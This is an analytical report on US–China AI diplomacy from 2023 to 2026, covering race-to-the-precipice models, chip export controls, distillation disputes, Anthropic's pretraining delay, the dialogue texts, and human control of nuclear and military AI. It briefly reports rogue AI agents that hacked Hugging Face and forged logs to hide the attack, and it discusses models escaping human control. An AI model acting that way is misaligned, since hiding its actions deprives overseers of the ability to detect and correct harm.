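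The race also leaves the racers worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a sequel of sorts to *Racing to the Precipice*, gives a formula for a team's expected payoff. Two ignorant teams with e = 1 each choose a precaution of 0.5 and expect a payoff of 0.25. If both took complete precautions, each would still win half the time and expect a payoff of 0.5. Both would gain from an agreement to do so, but each would be tempted to break it.

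### What the result depends on

In the model, only one competitor can win the race, and second place is worth little when enmity is high. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, described a different contest in June 2026. According to Asia Times (2026), he said, "China's greatest advantage was never about building the largest model." He expected the companies that install AI in factories, connect the data and retrain workers to earn more than model developers. If China mainly wants wide use of AI, it loses much less when an American company builds the most capable model first, and it has less reason to take risks to prevent that.

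But Zhu was talking about where the money would go, and a government can want both productive factories and the best model. Moonshot and other Chinese developers compete near the frontier. Trump said of AI in July, "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win." An American government that believes this may hurry even if China isn't racing.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the usual argument for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The paper argues that they overestimate the prize, underestimate the dangers of speed and forget that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. The last point seems strong if Beijing is reacting to Washington,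 but weak if it has already decided what to do.

Precautions may not always slow a team down. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which a developer that ignores safety may be found out and earn nothing because nobody adopts its product. If the chance of exposure is high enough, caution is more profitable. But OpenAI and Anthropic both still sell leading models after the hacking incidents of July 2026, so the real penalty looks much lighter than the one in the paper.

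Whether safety conflicts with competition also depends on the chance of disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a simple game between two developers, each either always safe or always unsafe. Against a safe rival, a developer earns 59 points if it is safe and 121.6 if it is unsafe and avoids disaster, so safety is the better choice only when the chance of disaster is above about 51%. Against an unsafe rival, those scores fall to 5.4 and 68, and the threshold rises to 92%.

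Between those two figures, each developer does best by copying the other, so mutual caution and mutual recklessness are both stable. Talks could help most here, because neither side would want to break an agreement that the other was keeping. The figures depend on the game's invented payoffs and are not estimates of real risk. The experiment's main finding was that falling behind leads players to develop unsafely, which is a reason to worry about the trailing developer as well as the leader.

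*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete stop to full speed. It finds a similar middle range of conditions in which either racing or pacing can last. Greater danger, faster progress on safety and more patient firms all favor pacing. Yet racing remains possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can. Better safety techniques alone would therefore not be enough to rule out racing, because each firm's choice would still depend on what it expects the other to do.

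### The argument from a lead

Bessent said in May that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to stay ahead, and that the American lead was why Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails, The Daily Signal reported. In November he called the lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, also thinks talks and pressure are compatible. According to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), he accepts that a safety dialogue helps relations but wants tighter export controls to make the lead as long as possible.

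Chinese officials say the restrictions damage the relationship that talks depend on. After new American chip rules in November, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the rules ran "counter to the common understandings reached by the two sides", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry said the rules departed from the consensus between the two presidents. Neither the spokesperson nor the ministry threatened to end the AI talks in these statements.

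The race model can represent both claims. The American one is about the lead, Δ, and the Chinese one is about enmity, e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's precaution is 0.4. If export controls lengthen the lead to 0.3 but raise enmity to 0.75, precaution stays at 0.4, so the controls don't improve safety. No one knows how to measure either quantity in the real world, so the model can't show which effect is larger.

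The American claim has a weakness, because a developer's room for caution depends on its lead over the second team, which is usually another American company. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei put the usual gap between American frontier developers at a few months at most, and their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than 6–12 months. A longer lead over China gives OpenAI or Anthropic little extra room to be careful unless the American companies also restrain one another.

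It is also unclear whether the American lead is why Beijing agreed to talks. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted them because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. The Center for American Progress suggested that Beijing had a motive in either case, because the Communist Party probably worries less about its own laboratories than about an American one rushing out a model that nobody can control.

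### Chips and copied models

The United States has banned exports of high-end Nvidia chips to China since October 2022. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) set conditions for licensing H200-class chips, Nvidia's second tier. An independent laboratory must check every shipment, and the applicant must list remote users from China and several other countries. If restrictions destroy trust, partly easing them should have earned some goodwill.

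China has ordered few H200 chips. In November, Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" and said Chinese companies were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind. He gave no sales figures. The conditions on sales may have put buyers off, or Beijing may prefer to do without chips that Washington could cut off again. If the second explanation is right, easing export controls would win less cooperation than Chinese complaints suggest.

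Other restrictions continued. On May 31, about two weeks after the Beijing meeting, the Commerce Department's export control office confirmed that companies headquartered in China still needed licenses for advanced chips wherever they operated (BIS 2026). On November 16, the day Trump left for Asia, the department issued a much broader rule, effective immediately, that requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil because someone might divert them to China.

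The November rule also covers remote access, in which Chinese companies rent computing power abroad without importing chips. Data centers worldwide now need an American license to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The data centers must also identify their end users, according to Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

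The other main dispute is over copying through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. This is far cheaper than starting from scratch and needs fewer advanced chips. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, White House officials publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation, and the administration issued a cybersecurity warning about it in September. The administration also considered action against Chinese open-weight models but, after American technology companies objected, had taken none by September.

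| Restriction or accusation | What followed in the AI talks |
|---|---|
| May 31: guidance on chips for Chinese companies abroad | By late July the two governments were preparing an AI dialogue |
| July–September: accusations of copying | September 20–24: officials discussed AI, and the presidents agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 16: rule on chips and remote access | November 19: Trump and Xi met as planned and discussed AI |

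None of these disputes stopped the talks. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule but in the same statement asked Washington to return to consultations. The Fudan scholars had written before the Beijing meeting that both sides valued communication on AI even though the rivalry over chips and models had not eased.

A weaker version of the Chinese claim is still plausible, that restrictions limit what talks can achieve even if they don't end them. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist, predicted in July that the September meeting would yield only "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" because Washington would not compromise on technology. A dialogue and a communication channel are more valuable than such clauses, but neither limits what anyone can build. American officials had also kept chips out of the September talks, which probably protected the talks.

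Diplomacy can also affect how the US competes with China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, to avoid a "blow up" with China, Newsday reported. If so, concern for relations with Beijing temporarily weakened export control enforcement. People who want the US to have the longest possible lead have reason to object to that, whatever they think of safety talks.

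### Slowing down by choice

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI research done by AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing all companies and countries together.

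Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in safety was no longer enough and that developers had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly (Amodei, 2026). On November 30 he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

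He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of a 6–12 month lead over Chinese models. But a six-week delay in one stage of training does not necessarily delay a company's progress by six weeks, because its researchers keep working. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated for the AI Futures Project that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, and thought this was a slight underestimate.

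The waiting period causes more delay because it applies again to each new model. Lifland estimated that a 14-day wait, maintained throughout a period of rapid progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, in the researchers' sense, by 37 days, and that the 60-day wait Amodei wants in law would delay it by 126. Their estimate is not independent of Lifland's because they used the AI Futures Project's model. Even 126 days is far short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

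These forecasts weaken both the argument that the delay would postpone danger and the objection that it helps a rival. A loss of two or three days is about 1% of the American lead. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make the model harder to steal, because that benefit doesn't depend on when dangerous capabilities arrive.

The objection has much more force against a long pause. In the earlier example with a lead of 0.1, a leader that raised its precaution from 0.2 to 0.3 lost the race to a rival with a precaution of just under 0.2, so its restraint changed who won without improving safety. Amodei makes a version of this argument, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

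A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave a numerical argument against stopping alone. If things would go well 80% of the time with Anthropic in the lead and only 60% of the time with someone else, then stopping makes a good outcome less likely. But OpenAI or a laboratory in Beijing could make the same argument about itself. If each company trusts itself more than the others, none of them stops, even when all of them think the danger is serious.

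Some critics think Anthropic is moving too fast. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considered 14 days hopelessly inadequate and wanted developers to stop. Lifland argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. The United States would then be risking part of its lead without being able to predict China's response.

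Amodei also wants coordination with China, but with firm export controls. His position is consistent, since a longer lead would leave more time to be careful. But a Chinese official could easily see it as a request to slow down from a company that wants to keep China behind. Karpf (2026), an American critic, made a related complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asking whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

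If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers that learn partly from American models would have less to copy, so their progress might slow too. This makes it harder to tell who gains from a pause, and nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much they depend on copying. Outsiders have just as much trouble telling whether an American pause is real. Another commenter on the same post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway.

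## What the two governments have said and agreed since 2023

Slowing AI development in both countries at once would require a far more demanding agreement than anything the United States and China have put in writing. Their shared written record on AI since 2023 is a handful of sentences, and they held no official dialogue on AI for the 28 months between May 2024 and September 2026.

### From Woodside to Geneva

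Biden and Xi agreed in Woodside in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, but their readouts differed on the purpose. The White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety. Beijing listed a government dialogue on AI among several new areas of cooperation without stating its purpose. Xi and Foreign Minister Wang Yi appeared serious about wanting an emergency line for AI, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper he believed in their conviction but that "their level of urgency was considerably lower than ours".

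The talks took place in a Geneva hotel on May 14, 2024. The Japan Times (2024) reported that they lasted seven hours, with roughly nine officials on each side. Afterwards the White House said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Neither government gave a date for a second round.

Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials had dismissed runaway AI as an academic worry and quickly turned to export controls. Sullivan thought Beijing tended to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. He also thought loss of control seemed abstract to Chinese officials because their companies focused on practical applications.

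In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted towards politics and trade.

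The mismatch between the delegations was probably a smaller problem than the export controls on chips. China's account also listed officials from its science and industry ministries, and even a delegation of only engineers would have had instructions to complain about the controls. Nearly everyone who has publicly described Geneva as a failure is American. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* gives a milder account, in which the meeting was for "setting up the table" and was not meant to produce immediate results.

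### The pause

Biden and Xi reached one more understanding, on human control of nuclear weapons, in Lima that November. Sullivan says he then urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found them not particularly interested.

Beijing kept the subject open by listing AI among promising areas for cooperation in its readout of the presidents' October 2025 meeting in South Korea. In January 2026 Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos for official talks to resume, and in February Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. Both statements appear in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article published after the Beijing meeting. Neither Zhao nor Fu spoke for the government, but their remarks show that influential people in China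 already wanted talks when only a small circle had heard of Mythos.

The main obstacle in Washington was the belief that AI was a race with one winner. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said as late as May 2026 that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

### What changed in Washington

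On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. The company offered selected defenders access through Project Glasswing, which had grown to 150 organizations in 15 countries by July, none of them Chinese, according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

The White House reacted quickly. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reported that by April 17 the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was planning to meet Amodei to discuss the model. Bessent was alarmed after meeting the heads of America's top banks and advised colleagues that the government should review future models before release, an idea the administration had denounced for more than a year. By the second week of May, officials were telling the Los Angeles Times that they had quietly explored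 reviving talks on an emergency channel with China. Sullivan said the administration's attitude had "all changed in the past few weeks".

Chinese officials feared that someone could use Mythos and other American models against China's economy, according to OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*. MacCarthy and Schonander say Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, while Semafor, citing The New York Times, described this as a refusal to give Beijing access. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, said Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair".

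The US and China can agree to worry about criminals using AI much more easily than they can agree to hack less themselves. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) pointed out that both countries were testing frontier models for offensive hacking, possibly against each other. The US National Security Agency was already trying out Mythos, and in November 2025 Anthropic had accused Beijing of using its Claude model to automate parts of an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations.

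The timing makes it very likely that Mythos changed minds in Washington. It may not be the whole explanation, because Trump was due in Beijing anyway and officials preparing a state visit look for things to announce. In China, the model seems to have strengthened an existing interest.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing produced an agreement to hold talks on AI. The White House fact sheet of May 17 covered aircraft, farm goods, rare earths and new boards for trade and investment. *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, a Heritage Foundation paper (Harding, 2026), reviews that fact sheet and Wang Yi's May 15 briefing, and lists nothing on AI from either. But Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the three most important achievements of the meeting. On May 19, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue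 on AI between the two governments.

Bessent and Guo seemed to have different talks in mind. Bessent wanted best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Guo said the two countries would promote the development of AI and improve its governance, which could cover almost anything. Before the visit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had come closer to the subject of safety when he said the two sides should "check brakes before setting off".

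Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks. They took about eighteen.

### New York, September 2026

The gap helped people who wanted serious talks in at least one way, because a great deal of new evidence emerged over the summer. In July, nearly 700 rogue agents built on OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, and tried to hide the attack by forging logs. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026), a Reuters report, describes the attack and the American plans for the talks. Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, and had floated the idea that American and Chinese developers should "police themselves" and share information to prevent them. It also wanted to complain about the distillation of American models.

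Chinese officials repeatedly told the Americans how important the talks were, and saw them as a major result for the coming summit. Around the same time, China's internet regulator publicly warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks", a clear change from Geneva, where the Chinese delegation had treated the subject as theoretical. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI, helped lay the groundwork from outside government by asking Chinese contacts what they thought of the American proposals.

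Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met on September 20. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The earlier talks in Geneva don't count as the first under this description because they were separate from the trade talks.

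The two governments agree that the exchange took place but gave very different amounts of detail. The Chinese account in China Daily has one sentence on AI, after several lines on trade. Bessent said his proposed alert system would cover incidents affecting national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Neither side has published an agenda or a list of the technical staff who attended.

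### The state visit and its two texts

Before receiving Xi at the White House on September 24, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was and added, "That is China's position also." Xi did not say this when he spoke beside Trump a few hours later. Trump had some basis for the claim. According to Chen, China had signed the Carolina Principles earlier that month, a G20 text that discourages governments from writing AI-specific rules. China has many such rules at home, so its signature may have been a courtesy to the American hosts.

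Xinhua's account of the meeting, *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026), attributes a more cautious view to Trump. According to the article, Trump stressed the importance of continuing the dialogue and called AI a technology that bears on the future of humanity. Xi urged the two countries to draw on their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other", which sounds like a reference to export controls. Trump's remarks are a Chinese paraphrase of what he said in private, so they deserve about as much caution as Bessent's paraphrases of Xi.

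The White House released its fact sheet late on Friday, September 25, and Beijing did not immediately comment, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The Chinese version followed on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passage from each.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
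| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The passages match so closely, sentence by sentence, that officials probably worked from a common draft. The difference between "by" and "in" matters because a meeting in late October would have kept the American promise but not the Chinese one. The White House may have preferred the looser word because the US Treasury had said in early September that the two sides might meet in October.

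"SI" and "AI" cover the same technology for now, but the difference between the terms could matter more later. If the new definition that Trump has ordered is narrower, the two governments will have made promises about different sets of systems. Beijing might then decide that an incident involving an ordinary model qualifies for a warning, and Washington might disagree.

Neither text mentions catastrophe, loss of control or weapons, and neither says who will attend the dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that they also don't specify which incidents are serious enough for the channel.

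### Shenzhen and the missing November round

In his November 10 speech, Bessent said that the presidents' talks in Shenzhen would advance the AI dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare testing methods and ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue included neither topic, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

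Trump and Xi met on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The report doesn't say what the guardrails are, so it is a thin basis for claiming an agreement. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks together.

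The most specific result was the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described the next day. More than a week later, neither government had explained how it would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

It is unclear whether the promised November round of the AI dialogue ever took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a date for it. By December 5 there was no readout or other public sign of a separate session. Officials may have met privately, as they did before Trump's visit to Beijing. Or the two governments may regard the presidents' conversation as the "next exchange", in which case both kept their word. That would be a generous reading, since the presidents were going to meet in Shenzhen anyway and a short conversation between them can't replace a day's work by people who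 test models.

Trump and Xi's fourth meeting of the year is due in mid-December, at the G20 leaders' summit in Miami. Trade will probably take up most of it. According to AsiaOne, tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side and the future of the tariff truce both seem to have been left for that meeting. Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, citing unnamed sources, that Washington had stripped down the wider G20 agenda by July and was treating the summit as a backdrop for the two leaders. Neither government has announced an AI item for Miami. Setting a date for the next round of the dialogue would require almost nothing of them.

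### What counts as agreed

In the table below, "agreed" means both governments put the point in writing. "One side only" means one government, or an official speaking for it, announced something the other has not confirmed in writing. "Denied" means at least one government has publicly ruled the idea out.

| Outcome | Class | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Government talks on AI, November 2023 | Agreed | Both Woodside readouts |
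| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Agreed | Both Lima readouts |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Agreed | Both September texts |
| Another exchange by or in November 2026 | Agreed | Both September texts |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Both September texts |
| Keeping powerful models from non-state actors, May 2026 | One side only | Bessent |
| "Super intelligence" as the shared term | One side only | White House |
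| Joint prevention of misuse and abuse, September 2026 | One side only | Wang Yi |
| Minimum guardrails, November 2026 | One side only | Press reports, apparently from Trump's account |
| Humans in major military decisions, November 2026 | One side only | Bessent |
| Comparing methods for testing models | Proposed | Bessent |
| Developers policing themselves and sharing information on attacks | Proposed | American officials, according to Chen |
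| A treaty | Denied | Bessent |
| New limits on AI | Denied | Trump |
| A coordinated slowdown | Denied | Chinese foreign ministry |

The May 2026 agreement to hold talks is hard to classify because Beijing put it in writing, while Washington described it mostly through Bessent's interviews. The September texts have since replaced it.

Four of the five agreed items are arrangements for communicating. The other, the nuclear statement, is about what AI should be allowed to do, and it dates from the Biden administration. This may not be a bad record for two rivals that had stopped talking, but they have not yet agreed in writing on any danger from frontier models.

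### How the talks are built

Putting finance officials in charge was partly Beijing's idea. Before the May summit, China suggested a formal AI dialogue led by Bessent and Vice Finance Minister Liao Min, according to Chen. Other names came up later, including Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Communist Party's top committee who coordinates policy on technology, AI and semiconductors. Beijing settled on He Lifeng, who handles trade.

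The New York meeting was the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, so the two teams already knew each other and didn't have to argue about who should chair a new forum. But the link to trade could soon become a problem because the tariff truce expires in January. If the trade talks collapse, the two governments will have to decide whether to continue the AI dialogue without them. Ding would have had more relevant authority than He, who has no obvious power over Chinese AI developers.

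Like MacCarthy and Schonander, Chris McGuire favors keeping export controls out of the talks, as American officials did in September. Keeping them out should prevent a repeat of the Geneva meeting, and it lets members of Congress who are hostile to China support safety talks without appearing to favor looser chip controls.

Keeping chip controls out of the safety talks removes the subject Beijing most wants to discuss. Looser controls were among Xi's top requests for the state visit, according to Roytburg. The separation has also been one-sided, because Washington planned to raise its own complaint about distillation. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why copied models belong in a conversation about safety when chips do not. Leaving out both subjects would be easier to defend and would leave more time to discuss AI risks.

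Several Chinese scholars want the dialogue to focus on technical exchange. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, considers a sweeping framework unrealistic. She suggests that the two sides compare how they evaluate models, run joint or parallel exercises based on imagined incidents, and agree on terminology. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also favors exchanges on evaluation and incident reporting, but says China would not accept "being folded passively into" review systems that Washington alone had defined. She warns against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models. These are not official positions. Sun Chenghao, Xiao's colleague at Tsinghua, is more ambitious and wants the two countries to agree on red lines for AI in nuclear command systems.

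Technical exchange suits two governments that distrust each other, because an engineer can explain how to run a test without revealing how a particular model performed. But experts might compare tests for years while nobody decides what should happen to a model that fails. The opposite problem arises when senior politicians meet without experts. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore want each delegation to include both officials with real authority and specialists from the relevant agencies.

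### A narrow agenda and a wider one

MacCarthy and Schonander proposed the most detailed narrow agenda in July. They would start with three risks from AI models:

- help with cyberattacks;
- help with making or using biological, chemical or nuclear weapons;
- unreliable output, such as defective code, that causes catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure.

Officials would share methods for testing models and reducing these risks. They would not discuss export controls, Chinese access to American models or whether China should restrict its open-source releases, although they could work on making open models more secure.

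MacCarthy and Schonander base the talks on "parallel" action, an idea from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, rather than on negotiation. Each country would adopt a precaution because it saw the benefit for itself, whatever the other did. Their model is the 2024 nuclear statement. They think Biden and Xi each already wanted humans in control of nuclear weapons and negotiated only when and where to say so. They think it is too early for the "modest constraints" on AI capabilities that McGuire has suggested, or for the red lines proposed by the analyst Paul Triolo.

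This plan could survive almost any quarrel because neither side gives anything up, but that also limits what it can do. Countries don't need an agreement to take precautions they would take anyway, and they won't take precautions in parallel that would lose them the lead if each is waiting for the other. The three initial risks also leave out loss of control, even though the methods to discuss include alignment and keeping models in secure environments.

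The Center for American Progress urged a wider agenda in September. It wanted a ministerial discussion and a presidential statement on loss of control, and it also wanted the two governments to explore pacing. It agreed with MacCarthy and Schonander that arguments over export controls should not use up the time.

The September texts are much closer to the narrow agenda. They provide for an exchange of views and a way to communicate between meetings, which MacCarthy and Schonander had also suggested, but they commit neither government to any precaution. Pacing has little chance while both governments reject the idea.

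A joint sentence on loss of control looks more achievable, because Xi and Bessent have both said publicly that people must stay in charge of AI. The two governments would find it harder to agree on what a developer must do when a model starts to escape human control.

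## Human control of nuclear weapons and military AI

The United States and China have agreed in writing on only one limit to what AI may do. When Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, both governments recorded "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Two years later Bessent said Trump and Xi had reached a broader understanding on military AI, but neither government has published its wording.

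### How each side worded the Lima understanding

In the White House (2024) readout, the leaders affirm the need for human control over the use of nuclear weapons and stress that countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

The main Chinese readout, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), repeats the nuclear phrase word for word in English but omits military AI in general and the American line about addressing the risks of AI systems. A spokesperson's account, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), appeared about four hours later and includes all three points. Beijing therefore accepted both points about weapons, though it gave the one on military AI much less prominence.

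In all three accounts, the nuclear pledge itself does not mention AI, and only the surrounding text connects the two. None of the accounts defines "human control".

### How the two sides negotiated it

Sullivan had announced a more ambitious goal in June 2023. Deccan Herald reported that the White House wanted a global accord barring AI from ever authorizing the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision loop. In May 2024 a State Department official urged China to match the United States' 2022 commitment to human control, according to RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international studies.

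In September 2024, a summit in Seoul on military AI, separate from the AI summit series, adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action", which China did not sign, Fortune (2024) reported. The blueprint called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The Lima sentence, two months later, covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Beijing may have found the narrower wording easier to accept, or it may have preferred to make the promise directly to Washington.

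Sullivan (2026) later wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. He gave two reasons: Chinese officials are inherently skeptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and agreeing to the statement would expose a difference with Russia, which had opposed similar language in international bodies. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* also describes months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks.

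According to the White House (2024) transcript, reporters in Lima asked Sullivan whether China had changed its position. He replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," and added, "We had this agreement today." When asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement, he said, "No, obviously not." This history comes almost entirely from the American side, and Chinese officials may remember the negotiation differently.

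### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

Bessent described the November 2026 understanding in three ways in a single television interview, all quoted by AsiaOne:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These are quite different promises. Taken literally, the first would rule out the guns on many warships that fire automatically at incoming missiles because a sailor could not react in time. Neither president probably meant to give those up. The third is the most plausible description of what they agreed, but also the weakest, because it covers only the launch of "major" operations. Bessent did not explain what makes an operation "major".

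No written statement from the talks contains any of these versions. The Chinese readout, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports a general remark by Xi that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", but it doesn't mention military AI. It does record one agreement, to draw up an action plan for the relationship, so it could have recorded one on weapons too.

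Beijing does not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied Bessent's account. The two sides probably discussed the subject, since Bessent had said before the trip that he expected the new dialogue to cover human judgment. He may have summarized the conversation fairly, or turned Xi's general remark into something more specific. In May, Wang (2026) had warned in *Could military AI use be on the agenda* that the two sides might struggle to agree on military AI. Silence has little downside for Beijing, because it avoids contradicting Trump and commits the Chinese military to nothing.

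### What a human would have to control

A nuclear launch is the last of several steps, and AI could play a part in each. The table lists the steps leading to a launch in response to a warning of attack. The last column shows how the Lima sentence, read literally, applies to each step.

| Step | What AI could do | Does the Lima sentence cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: satellites and radar pick up a possible attack | Separate missiles from sunlight, fires and sensor faults | No |
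| Assessment: officers judge whether the attack is real | Estimate the probability, size and targets of the attack | No |
| Advice: commanders prepare possible responses | Rank the options and predict the enemy's reaction | No |
| Decision: the leader orders a strike or refuses | Decide in the leader's place | Yes |
| Transmission: staff authenticate the order and send it | Check codes and route the message | Unclear |
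| Launch: crews carry out the order | Replace the crews | Unclear, since a human has already decided |

The early steps in a launch decision matter a great deal. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. He was right, and investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, so a country could replace every officer in his position with an AI system and still comply with the Lima sentence, as long as a human gave the final order.

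The United States promised more on its own in 2022 than it has agreed with China. It committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons, which would probably cover a job like Petrov's, assessing warnings of a missile attack.

China has long said it would never use nuclear weapons first, which should leave its leaders under less pressure to decide quickly. But according to the Pentagon's reports on the Chinese military, China is building the ability to fire back before incoming missiles land. If so, its leaders could have about as little time to decide as an American president would.

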